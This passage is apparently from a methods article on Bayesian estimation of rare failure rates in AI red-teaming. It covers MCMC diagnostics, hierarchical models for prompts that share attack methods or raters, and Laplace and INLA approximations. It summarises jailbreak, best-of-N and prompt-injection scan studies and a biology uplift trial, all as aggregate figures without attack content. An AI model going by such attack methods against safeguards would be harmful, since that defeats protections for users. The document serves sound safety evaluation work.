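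### Do the chains agree?

A single run can look stable while stuck in one part of the posterior. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four runs, called chains, from widely scattered starting points. The standard check, R-hat, divides the spread of the pooled draws by the typical spread within one chain. If the chains have settled in different places, the pooled spread is larger and R-hat exceeds one. The current version splits each chain in half, which also reveals a chain that is still drifting. Vehtari and colleagues advise using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01, because the older limit of 1.1 missed too many chains that had not converged.

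The traditional R-hat could also miss a chain that had failed to explore the tails, a fault that matters for intervals. Vehtari and colleagues simulated this with four chains, giving one a third of the variance of the others. Over 1,000 repetitions, the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1. Their new version also compares how far each chain's draws lie from the overall median, and it detected the faulty chain.

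They also recommend a separate effective sample size (ESS) for the tails, since a sampler can estimate an average well and an extreme percentile badly. Their tail-ESS is the smaller of the ESS values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. They set the minimum at 400 to make the diagnostics themselves reliable, but the table shows that an ESS of 400 still leaves a 7% error in an upper bound. A red team reporting a two-sided 95% interval should compute the ESS at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles instead.

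Running more chains cannot make up for chains that are too short. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, note that pooling chains reduces random error but leaves the bias from their starting points, which only longer chains remove.

### A clean test with a flat prior on log-odds

Sometimes there is no posterior to sample. An analyst who works in log-odds may give them a flat prior, meaning equal density at every value from minus to plus infinity. On the failure-rate scale, this is the Beta(0, 0) prior, which gives no valid posterior after a clean test. With k = 0, the density on the log-odds scale is proportional to

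(1 − p)^n

As the log-odds fall toward minus infinity, p approaches zero and this expression approaches one. The area under the curve is therefore infinite, so no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution.

A sampler will still run, but once the failure rate is far below 1/n, the density is almost flat and the sampler accepts nearly every move. With n = 100 attempts, going from log-odds of −14 to −20 changes the density by less than 0.01%. The chain drifts toward ever smaller rates, and its 95th percentile tends to fall as the run gets longer. An analyst who stops at an arbitrary point could report a very low upper bound that reflects only the length of the run.

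The mistake is easy to make in Stan, which gives any parameter without a stated prior a flat prior on the scale where it is declared. A probability declared between 0 and 1 therefore gets the harmless uniform prior, but an unrestricted log-odds parameter gets the flat log-odds prior that causes the problem. The same problem occurs in a hierarchical model with a flat prior on the typical log-odds if none of the attack methods produced a failure. The chains usually differ from one another, which raises R-hat, and the ESS does not grow in proportion to the number of draws. The only fix is a prior whose total probability is finite.

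### Funnels in hierarchical models

In a common hierarchical model of the red team's twelve attack methods, the log-odds θ_j of method j come from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

Because the plausible range of θ_j widens with τ, a plot of θ_j against log τ looks like a funnel, with a narrow neck at small τ and a wide mouth at large τ. Betancourt and Girolami (2013), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, explain that this shape appears when data are sparse. The neck has high density but small volume, while the mouth has low density but large volume, so the two can hold comparable shares of the probability.

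Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally uses one step size everywhere. The simulation is stable only if the step size is less than about twice the posterior's standard deviation in its narrowest direction. Where the data add little information, this allows steps of up to 0.1 in the funnel's neck at τ = 0.05 and up to 4 in its mouth at τ = 2. A step size that suits the mouth therefore makes the simulation unstable in the neck.

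The sampler records a divergence when the simulated energy drifts too far from its starting value. A divergence may mean there is a region the sampler cannot enter properly. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida suggest plotting the divergent draws against τ, because in a funnel they collect at small values. If the draws miss the funnel's neck, the estimate of how much the attack methods differ is too high, and the model shares too little information between them.

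The standard example uses estimates of how much coaching raised test scores in eight schools. Vehtari and colleagues fitted the model with cautious settings and kept 4,000 draws. They saw many divergences, and the effective sample size for τ was only 67, and 82 in the tails. One chain could not reach the smallest values of τ, while another stayed near them for too long.

Rewriting the model fixed this. In the non-centred form, the sampler works with new variables z_j, each with a standard Gaussian prior, and computes the log-odds from them:

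θ_j = μ + τ · z_j

The model is the same, but the prior spread of z_j no longer depends on τ, so the prior has no funnel. Using this form with the same settings, Vehtari and colleagues got no divergences, R-hat values all below 1.01 and effective sample sizes all above 400.

The non-centred form suits methods with few or no failures. For a method with many failures, the data fix θ_j, so z_j has to be close to (θ_j − μ)/τ, which depends strongly on τ. *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics* (2019) explains that this dependence creates a new funnel. A red team could easily have eleven methods with no failures and one with sixty. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida describe using different forms for different groups, or an intermediate form with a weight for each group.

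If divergences remain, Betancourt and Girolami recommend reducing the step size until the estimates stop changing and divergences are rare, or at least running one extra chain with smaller steps as a check. In their test on a funnel with 51 parameters, divergences began at an acceptance rate of about 65%, which is optimal according to the usual theory.

### Testing the whole computation

R-hat cannot detect a programming mistake, because four chains sampling the wrong posterior will agree with each other. The risk grows when a language model writes the sampler. Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) warn in *AI4BayesCode* that leaving out one part of a model can silently corrupt the results, and that few people validate such code.

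Simulation-based calibration tests the model code and the sampler together. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a true failure rate from the prior.
2. Simulate a test at that rate.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated results and keep, say, 100 nearly independent draws.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true rate.
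5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If everything is correct, each count from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the plot is flat. Posteriors that are too narrow give a U shape, because the true rate is too often above or below most of the draws. Posteriors that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and draws that are too high give too many low counts. When Talts and colleagues applied the test to the eight-schools model, the non-centred form passed, but the centred form gave values of τ that were too large.

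A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior also passes the plain version of the test. The true rate and the draws come from the same distribution, so the true rate is equally likely to have any rank among the draws. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) address this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, particularly the likelihood. Even so, the test cannot show whether the model describes real attacks, because all its data come from the model.

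Passing the test implies that intervals have correct coverage on average over the prior, for every width that the draws can resolve. Coverage at a fixed failure rate may still be wrong, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also notes that even exact Bayesian inference does not generally provide correct coverage at a fixed rate.

The averaging can also hide computational errors for the result a red team is most likely to see, which is no failures (k = 0). Under a uniform prior, only about ten of 1,000 simulated tests of 100 attempts have k = 0, so a computation that is wrong only in that case could still pass. For a single rate, the analyst can keep only the simulated tests that match the observed count, because the counts in step 4 should be uniform for each possible dataset separately. This is impractical for twelve methods, since the exact pattern of results would almost never recur. *Posterior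 SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) instead draws the true values from the posterior for the observed data, simulates new data from them and fits both datasets together. This concentrates the test on values that are plausible given the observed data.

### Other accurate routes

Beta quantiles are enough for a single rate with a Beta prior, or for several rates with independent Beta priors. To compare two models, the analyst can draw 100,000 independent values from each Beta posterior and subtract them in pairs, with no chains to check.

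A grid works well with one to three parameters and any prior. The analyst evaluates the unnormalized posterior at every grid point, divides by the total and adds up the probabilities until they reach the required level, such as 2.5% or 95%. The points must be close together where the posterior is concentrated. For 0 failures in 100 trials, cells 0.1 percentage points wide are too wide to resolve a lower end of 0.025%. A thousand cells evenly spaced in log-odds from −15 to 0, with the Jacobian included, locate both ends of the interval to within 1.5% of their values.

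The number of grid evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 100 points per parameter, three parameters need a million evaluations and fourteen need 10^28. Algebra can sometimes reduce the number of parameters first. If the twelve failure rates come from a common Beta distribution instead of a Gaussian on the log-odds scale, the analyst can integrate them out exactly, which leaves two parameters for the grid.

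Importance sampling uses independent draws from an easier distribution and weights them to represent the posterior. The simplest choice is to draw from the prior and weight each draw by its likelihood. A common diagnostic for the weights w is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

which equals the number of draws if all weights are the same and falls toward one if a single draw dominates. For a clean test with a uniform prior, the ESS is about 2/n of the number of draws. A million draws are worth about 20,000 after 100 attempts, but only 200 after 10,000, because almost all of them have failure rates that the test has ruled out. A prior concentrated at low rates wastes fewer.

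Drawing from a Laplace fit puts more draws where the posterior is concentrated, but the importance weights have infinite variance if the fit is on the log-odds scale, the prior is uniform and the test found no failures. About 1.8% of the posterior then lies more than four standard deviations below the center of the fit, yet nearly nine in ten runs of 4,000 draws contain no draw there. Missing that region changes the credible interval's upper bound by less than 1% but raises its lower bound by about 70%.

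The ESS formula may not reveal this, because it uses only the weights of draws that occurred. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida also criticize the formula for giving the same answer whatever quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Another diagnostic, Pareto k, uses the largest weights to estimate how heavy their tail is, and analysts usually distrust results when it exceeds about 0.7. It is safer to draw from a distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian, such as a Student t, which keeps the weights bounded in this example.

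### Computing time against the cost of attempts

A faster approximation can take more time overall if it is too cautious. To show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, a team using the Laplace fit on the log-odds scale needs about 2,200 more clean attempts than a team using the exact calculation. If a person takes one minute to label each response, labeling the extra attempts takes 37 hours. Computing the exact Beta quantile takes a fraction of a second and makes those attempts unnecessary. For a hierarchical model with a dozen attack methods, even an hour of sampling would be short compared with that much labeling.

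Computing time matters more when an analyst fits the model many times. Simulation-based calibration with 1,000 simulated tests, at one minute per fit, takes about 17 hours on one processor, although the fits can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets in most of their examples, and no example took more than a few hours on a computing cluster. A red team that refits its model after every attempt to choose the next one has less time, because it can't start the next attempt until the fit finishes. It could use a Laplace fit to choose attempts and run MCMC once at the end for the interval it reports.

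## Attempts that share a prompt, an attack method or a tester

The binomial calculation assumes that all attempts have the same failure rate and that no attempt affects another. But many red teams sample a model 50 times on each of 20 prompts, or ask a few testers to make hundreds of attempts each. Attempts on the same prompt tend to end the same way. If the team wants the average failure rate over all the prompts it might have written, 1,000 attempts on 20 prompts provide less information than 1,000 attempts on different prompts.

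### How much repetition costs

Write p_j for the failure rate of prompt j, and p̄ for the average rate over a large pool from which the team draws its prompts at random. Suppose repeated attempts on a given prompt are independent. Across the pool they are still correlated, because one failure makes it more likely that the team has drawn a prompt the model handles badly. The correlation between two attempts on the same prompt is

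ρ = Var(p_j) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. With m attempts on each prompt and n attempts in total, the variance of the observed failure rate is

p̄(1 − p̄)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When n attempts are split evenly among prompts, with m attempts per prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt. Each attempt shares its prompt with m − 1 others, and each of those adds a covariance of ρ times the variance of a single attempt. Dividing n by the multiplier gives the effective number of attempts. With 50 attempts per prompt, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 5.9, so 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 169 independent ones.

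Suppose the 1,000 attempts produce six failures, all on one prompt. The usual analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ is then 0.10 and the inflation is 6.0, so the result carries about as much information as one failure in 167 independent attempts. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for one in 167 is 0.14% to 3.3%, while treating all 1,000 attempts as independent gives 0.28% to 1.3%. If the six failures had come from six different prompts, the estimate of ρ would be slightly below zero, and the team would have no reason to widen the interval. If the team publishes only "6 in 1,000", readers can't tell which case applies.

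The correction is rough because a single bad prompt determines the estimate of ρ. A model of how failure rates vary between prompts can account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

### The beta-binomial and logistic-normal models

The beta-binomial model draws each prompt's failure rate from a common Beta distribution:

p_j ~ Beta(a, b), and k_j ~ Binomial(m, p_j)

where k_j is the number of failures on prompt j. The average rate is a/(a + b), and the within-prompt correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). Integrating over p_j gives the probability of k_j failures directly:

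P(k_j) = C(m, k_j) · B(a + k_j, b + m − k_j) / B(a, b)

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one.

The logistic-normal model, used earlier for the twelve attack methods, gives the prompts' log-odds of failure a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. It is easier to extend, since the analyst can add terms for the attack method, the tester or the language of the prompt. However, μ is the log-odds for the median prompt, and the average failure rate can be much higher than the median. If the median prompt fails 0.1% of the time and τ is 1.74, the average failure rate is about 0.43%.

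Neither model has a simple formula for the posterior. Given a and b, each p_j has a Beta posterior as before, but a and b are unknown. Their posterior is a product of Beta-function ratios, one for each prompt, and matches no standard distribution, though the analyst can still compute it on a grid over a and b. The logistic-normal model has no formula even for P(k_j), so the analyst usually samples every prompt's log-odds along with μ and τ. When several testers use the same prompts, each result depends on both a prompt and a tester, so the calculation no longer splits into separate groups. MCMC is the usual choice for such crossed designs.

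A test without failures gives no way to estimate ρ. The table shows how much the bound depends on ρ when 20 prompts with 50 attempts each produce no failures. The bound is the average failure rate at which the beta-binomial model gives a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Within-prompt correlation ρ | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 671 | 0.37% |
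| 0.1 | 169 | 0.86% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Applying the rule of three to the effective number of attempts would give 1.8% at ρ = 0.1, about twice the correct bound. Variance inflation mostly reflects occasional prompts that fail many times, whereas the chance of seeing no failures depends on how often the team draws any prompt that fails at all. The effective number of attempts is therefore a poor guide when there are no failures, although the resulting bound is cautious. The larger problem is that the bound varies by a factor of 46 with ρ, which the test can't measure. The team has to take ρ from earlier tests or from a prior, and should say which.

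### Five different questions about the same test

Once prompts have different failure rates, "the failure rate" could mean several things:

- the average rate over the pool of prompts
- the rate for one particular prompt
- the rate for the worst prompt in a set
- the rate for a new prompt from the same pool
- the chance of at least one failure in N tries

These questions can have very different answers even when the average failure rate across prompts is the same. That average is 1% in each row of the next table.

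| How rates vary between prompts | Chance that the worst of 20 prompts fails more than 10% of the time | At least one failure in 100 tries on one random prompt | At least one failure in 1,000 tries on one random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts at 1% | 0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 39% | 22% | 37% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never do | 18% | 1% | 1% |

Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), about half of all prompts fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, while one in twenty fails more than 6% of the time. More testing makes the estimates of the average and the spread more certain, but it can't make the range for a new prompt narrower than this, because the prompts themselves differ.

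The worst prompt depends on the upper tail of the distribution across prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure rate above a threshold t:

1 − P(p_j ≤ t)^n

The exponent assumes that the n queries are independent draws. The paper's 7,725 queries are 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, so at most 309 of them are independent.

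A large deployment can also include queries rarer than any in the test, such as a one-in-a-million query in a deployment of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this risk with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It fits a straight line to transformed values of the ten highest failure probabilities in a test set, then extends the line to larger numbers of queries. The paper acknowledges that using only ten values makes the forecast sensitive to which queries were in the test, and that the test set may be too small to show the extreme tail. Better sampling from the posterior can't fix either problem.

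Repeated tries on one prompt depend on the opposite tail. After many tries, nearly every prompt with a substantial failure rate has failed, so the remaining uncertainty concerns prompts with rates near zero. In the beta-binomial model, the chance that a random prompt survives N tries is approximately

Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function. The exponent a also determines the shape of the Beta density near zero. If the N tries instead use N different prompts, the chance of at least one failure is simply 1 − (1 − p̄)^N, which depends only on the average. All three rows of the table would then give 63% for 100 tries.

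Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this formula on 159 harmful requests. They made 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would produce at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. Putting each request's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p_j)^1000 gave a mean error of 12.04 percentage points over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Fitting a beta-binomial model and extrapolating from the observed share at 100 attempts reduced the error to 1.66 points. The formula does badly because it gives every request with 0 failures in 100 attempts a failure rate of exactly zero, the same mistake that gives the Wald interval zero width.

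The attacks in this experiment succeeded often. Between 72% and 100% of requests produced a failure within 1,000 attempts, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-defended models. The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually produces a failure. If the model never complies with some requests, the formula will overstate the risk at very large N, and 100 attempts aren't enough to identify those requests.

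The question a team asks should also determine how it allocates its attempts. For the average rate, 1,000 prompts tried once each are best, because the variance inflation is then 1. But a test with one attempt per prompt can't show how rates vary between prompts, because the probability of each result depends only on the average rate. A team that wants to know about the worst prompt or about repeated tries has to repeat its prompts.

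### A fixed set of prompts needs no MCMC

Sometimes the prompts in the test are the only ones of interest, for example when a regulator specifies a list. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed gpt-4o-mini on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word or word fragment, it refused 98. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so it can't distinguish a request the model always refuses from one it refuses 60% of the time.

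Longjohn and colleagues then sampled responses with ordinary randomness, 10 or 50 times per request, and gave each request's refusal probability a Jeffreys prior. The posteriors are separate Beta distributions, so the number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different probabilities. With 50 samples per request, the most likely number was 94. Based on the posterior for the lowest refusal probability, there was at least one request that the model almost never refused. For quantities whose posteriors have no formula, such as the mean and the minimum, Longjohn and colleagues drew 10,000 independent values from each Beta distribution and calculated the quantity for each set of draws, which involves no Markov chain.

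The figure is 94 partly because each request was sampled only 50 times. A request refused 50 times out of 50 still has a 2.3% posterior probability of a refusal rate at or below 95%, so the expected count would be about 98 out of 100 even if the model had refused every request every time. If each request had been sampled 10 times and always refused, the posterior probability of a refusal rate above 95% would be about 70%, and the expected count would be about 70.

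Longjohn and colleagues also tried choosing the next request to sample by how much it would reduce the uncertainty in this count. This gave no significant advantage over cycling through the requests in order, because most requests behaved alike.

Separate priors inflate the estimated average failure rate when an analyst averages over many prompts with rare failures. Suppose a team samples 100 prompts 50 times each and sees no failures in the 5,000 attempts. With a separate Jeffreys prior for each prompt, the posterior mean of each failure rate is about 1%, and the 95% interval for their average is roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. With one Jeffreys prior for a single shared rate, the upper bound is 0.04%. Each separate prior acts like half a failure, so the 100 priors add the equivalent of 50 failures that nobody saw. The interval is also narrow, so readers can't tell from its width that the priors produced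 it. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the common distribution of failure rates from all the prompts, although the prior on that distribution still affects the result when no attempt fails.

### Grouped questions and near-duplicate prompts

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulates grouped questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, as well as independent ones. The grouped simulation draws the average success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and a concentration d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, then draws each group's success rate from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). The within-group correlation is 1/(d + 1), which has a median of about 0.6, so the grouping is usually strong.

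Bowyer and colleagues analysed the simulated data with the same model, integrating out the groups' individual rates and then using importance sampling from the prior. Only their interval had the stated coverage at every sample size. Intervals that ignored the groups failed, and so did one based on a clustered standard error, a common correction that adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance.

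The Bayesian interval was again guaranteed to succeed, because the true rates came from its prior. It is more informative that the clustered standard error performed poorly. When failures are rare, it has the same faults as the Wald interval. For the six failures on one prompt in 1,000 attempts, it gives an interval of −0.5% to 1.7%, and for a test with no failures it gives an interval of zero width.

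*HiBayES*, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models to evaluation results grouped by task, subject area and model. The institute notes that solving a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars, which keeps samples small. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, AI models solved many tasks either always or never. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, as expected when ρ is large. The comparison used WAIC, which measures how well a model predicts new data, so it does not show whether the intervals have their stated coverage.

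Attempts can fall into groups that nobody has labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) ran four scans from Garak 25 times each on two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Garak is an open-source tool that scans language models for security weaknesses, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model processes). Many of its prompts are near-duplicates.

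Llewellyn and colleagues' model sorts prompts into clusters by similarity of meaning and gives each cluster one success rate with a uniform prior. The number of clusters is unknown, with a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. The posterior therefore has no closed form, but once the number of clusters is fixed, each cluster's rate has a Beta posterior. They used importance sampling for the number of clusters, with 10,000 draws from its prior, and drew the rates directly from their Beta posteriors. They found that counting prompts overstated the number of independent ones by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

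For one scan of Mamba, the ordinary mean was 31%, with a Wald interval of 22% to 40%. The clustered model gave 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%. The interval became narrower even though the number of independent prompts fell, because the model averages over the clusters in the scan as if they were the only topics of interest. The interval therefore omits the uncertainty from having drawn these topics instead of others, which variance inflation measures. Giving each cluster equal weight also changes the quantity being estimated from the average over prompts to the average over topics.

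The choice of grouping also adds uncertainty. When Llewellyn and colleagues used clusters labelled by people, the estimate for the same scan was 20%, well below the interval from the automatic clusters. In one of their scans, where the observed rate was 4%, giving each prompt its own uniform prior raised the estimate to 7%, with an interval of 6% to 9% for Mamba. The prior accounts for this increase almost exactly, since adding one success and one failure to 25 attempts at a rate of 4% gives 2/27, or 7.4%.

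### Prompts crossed with raters

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreaks in US English and Mexican Spanish. They gave 363 prompts to four models in both languages, each prompt once as text and once with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language, producing 52,272 ratings. An attempt counted as a failure if the rater scored the response above the lowest of five harm scores. The observed failure rates were 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% for GPT-5, 33.4% for Qwen Omni and 41.2% for Pixtral Large.

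Ford and colleagues fitted a logistic-normal model with a separate effect for each prompt and each rater. The intercept and the effects of model, language and other conditions had Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The standard deviations between prompts and between raters had exponential priors with mean 1. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler with four chains of 2,000 iterations each, 1,000 of them as warm-up, and reported R-hat values up to 1.02, slightly above the limit of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

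The estimated standard deviation between prompts was 1.74 on the log-odds scale. If the median prompt fails 5% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation below it fails 0.9% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation above it fails 23% of the time. Ford and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompts accounts for more of the variation than the choice of model, so a benchmark's headline rate depends heavily on its prompts.

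Switching from English to Spanish multiplied the odds of failure by 0.38 for Pixtral Large (95% interval 0.30 to 0.47) and by 0.53 for GPT-5 (0.42 to 0.67). Claude's rate hardly changed. Qwen Omni's observed rate rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, which made it the most vulnerable of the four in Spanish. Each language had a different group of nine raters, so any overall difference between languages may partly reflect differences between the groups. The change in ranking is better supported, because the same raters judged all four models within each language.

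Those intervals may still be too narrow. The 52,272 ratings cover only 5,808 responses, and the model includes no effect for the individual response. Nine ratings of the same unusually harmful answer therefore count as nine separate pieces of evidence, except for the correlation that the prompt's general effect explains. If the remaining correlation between ratings of one response were 0.3, the variance inflation would be 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and intervals that depend on differences between responses would need to be about 1.8 times as wide.

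The priors would also need to change for rarer failures. A failure rate of 0.1% corresponds to log-odds of −6.9, and the Gaussian prior for the intercept puts a probability of only about 3 in 10,000 on values that low. The prior makes little difference when a quarter of attempts fail and there are tens of thousands of ratings, but with a few hundred attempts and no failures, it would raise the interval's upper bound.

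### Novices in a biology laboratory

In tests of dangerous capabilities, attempts can be grouped by person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help people with little laboratory experience. The 153 participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks, and 77 of them could use language models as well as the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. In red-teaming terms, each completion counts as a failure.

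Four of the 77 participants with model access completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, so it had far fewer completions than it needed.

After seeing how few there were, they fitted a hierarchical logistic model to all five tasks. Each task had its own difficulty and its own effect of model access, both drawn from distributions shared across tasks, and each participant had a skill effect. They described the priors as weakly informative and used the No-U-Turn Sampler with four chains of 2,000 iterations.

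| Quantity | Ratio of completion rates, with models to without | 95% interval | Posterior probability that models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| A new task of the same kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

With uniform priors and only the nine completions, the probability that models help with the core tasks would be about 37%. The hierarchical model raises it to 78% because participants with model access did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The higher figure is more credible only if success at separate tasks is good evidence about completing the whole sequence.

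The 765 task results are not independent, because a participant who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at others. Hong and colleagues checked this with leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each result from the rest. Adding participant effects improved the score by 54, from −362.7 to −309.0. Drawing the task effects from a common distribution, instead of estimating each separately, improved it by only 1.8. The data are therefore strong evidence that participants differ, but give little evidence for or against a common distribution of task effects.

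That assumption matters most for the new task. Five tasks give little information about how much the benefit of model access varies between tasks, so the upper limit of 2.62 depends partly on the prior for that variation. The limit also applies to the models available in mid-2025.

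## Published comparisons of Laplace methods and MCMC on sparse data

The two-language jailbreak comparison and the biology trial both used MCMC to fit their hierarchical models. A Laplace method would have been faster, and statisticians have compared the two approaches on medical and simulated data with many zero counts. The accuracy of a Laplace method depends largely on which parameters it approximates with a Gaussian.

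### Joint, marginal and nested Laplace

A joint Laplace approximation fits one Gaussian to all the parameters at once. In the model of twelve attack methods, these are the twelve log-odds θ_j, their mean μ and their standard deviation τ. Each method contributes this factor to the posterior density:

(1/τ) · exp(−(θ_j − μ)²/(2τ²))

If every θ_j equals μ, the exponentials are all 1 and the twelve factors multiply to 1/τ^12, which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Under a half-normal prior for τ (the positive half of a Gaussian centred at zero), nothing counteracts this growth, so the posterior has no maximum and an optimizer moves toward τ = 0.

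The non-centred form removes the infinite peak, but a joint Gaussian can still misplace the interval for τ. Suppose each of the twelve methods fails 50 times in 1,000 attempts, and τ has a half-normal prior with scale 1. The joint density is highest where all the methods have the same rate, and the likelihood does not depend on τ there. A joint Gaussian fitted with log τ as a parameter therefore gives a 95% interval for τ of 0.25 to 4.0, whatever the number of attempts. The exact posterior has 95% of its probability below about 0.10.

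A marginal Laplace approximation uses Gaussians only for the group effects. For each pair of values of μ and τ, it approximates the probability of method j's count by

P(k_j | μ, τ) ≈ P(k_j | θ̂_j) · exp(−(θ̂_j − μ)²/(2τ²)) / √(1 + τ² · I_j)

where θ̂_j is the most probable log-odds for the method given μ and τ, p̂_j is the corresponding failure rate, and I_j = n · p̂_j(1 − p̂_j) is the curvature of the log-likelihood there. The factor 1/τ has cancelled against the width of the fitted Gaussian, so the result stays finite as τ approaches zero. The square root grows with τ, so twelve equal counts now count as evidence that the methods differ little.

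The analyst can then maximize over μ and τ or run MCMC on those two parameters alone. *Leveraging Sparsity to Improve No-U-Turn Sampling Efficiency for Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2026) tests the MCMC version, called embedded Laplace, and notes that differences between its results and those of a full MCMC run can reveal bias in the approximation.

*Integrated Nested Laplace Approximations (INLA)* (Martino and Riebler, 2019) describes how INLA replaces the MCMC step with numerical integration. In the attack-method model, μ and the θ_j have Gaussian priors, so INLA needs a grid only over τ. At each grid value, it computes the approximate posterior density of τ and an approximate distribution for each log-odds. It then averages those distributions over the grid, weighting them by the density of τ.

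INLA can approximate the distribution of each log-odds with a plain Gaussian, a full Laplace approximation or the default, which adjusts the Gaussian's centre and skewness. Martino and Riebler describe the plain Gaussian as very fast but usually not very accurate. They recommend INLA only for models with fewer than about 15 hyperparameters, such as variances, and only when the analyst wants the distribution of one parameter at a time. The average failure rate over twelve methods depends jointly on all their log-odds, so estimating it takes extra work.

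### The likelihood of a method with no failures

The likelihood for a method with no failures is nearly flat at low log-odds, so a flat prior there gives no valid posterior. With 100 attempts, raising the log-odds from −8 to −6 (a failure rate of 0.03% to 0.25%) lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.2, while raising them from −5 to −3 (0.7% to 4.7%) lowers it by 4.2. The lower end of the interval for such a method therefore depends almost entirely on μ and τ.

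Suppose μ = −5 and τ = 2, so the median method fails 0.67% of the time. For a method with no failures in 100 attempts, the exact 95% interval is 0.007% to 1.7%. The plain Gaussian gives 0.015% to 3.9%.

The marginal Laplace formula is much closer in this example, because it needs only the area under the curve. Its probability of no failures is 0.488, which is 1.7% above the exact 0.480. For exactly one failure, it is 2.1% too low. These errors depend on τ and disappear at τ = 0, so they distort the posterior for the spread. They also multiply across groups, so an average error of 1% per group changes the density by a factor of 2.7 with 100 groups.

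Adding groups doesn't make the Laplace approximation more accurate, because each new group adds another poorly determined parameter. In *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for penalized regression, Laplace gave no good estimates when the model had at least as many coefficients as observations. A red team that tries each prompt once and gives each its own log-odds is fitting a model with at least as many coefficients as observations.

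### INLA against long MCMC runs

Fong, Rue and Wakefield (2009), in *Bayesian inference for generalized linear mixed models*, found INLA accurate in general but less so for binomial data with few trials per observation. They called for diagnostic tools to flag inaccurate results. INLA took one to two seconds to fit models of seizure counts in 59 epilepsy patients, while 100,000 iterations of the MCMC program JAGS took four to six minutes. For a model of bone density with 230 subjects, INLA took 5 seconds and MCMC took 40 hours.

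Ferkingstad and Rue (2015), in *Improving the INLA approach for approximate Bayesian inference for latent Gaussian models*, repeated the hardest of the earlier simulations with a correction added to INLA. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 100 clusters of seven yes-or-no outcomes. The log-odds varied between clusters with a true variance of 1, and also depended on time and on which half of the clusters an outcome came from. In the half with rarer events, a typical cluster had about a 73% chance of having no events. For each dataset, they ran JAGS for a million iterations after a warm-up of 100,000 and kept every hundredth draw.

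| Method | Mean estimate of the variance (true value 1) | Mean estimate of the intercept (true value −2.5) | MCMC draws of the variance inside the nominal 95% INLA interval | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected INLA | 0.705 | −2.494 | 90.3% | 2.43 s |
| Corrected INLA | 0.952 | −2.562 | 94.2% | 2.74 s |
| MCMC | 0.946 | −2.537 | – | not reported |

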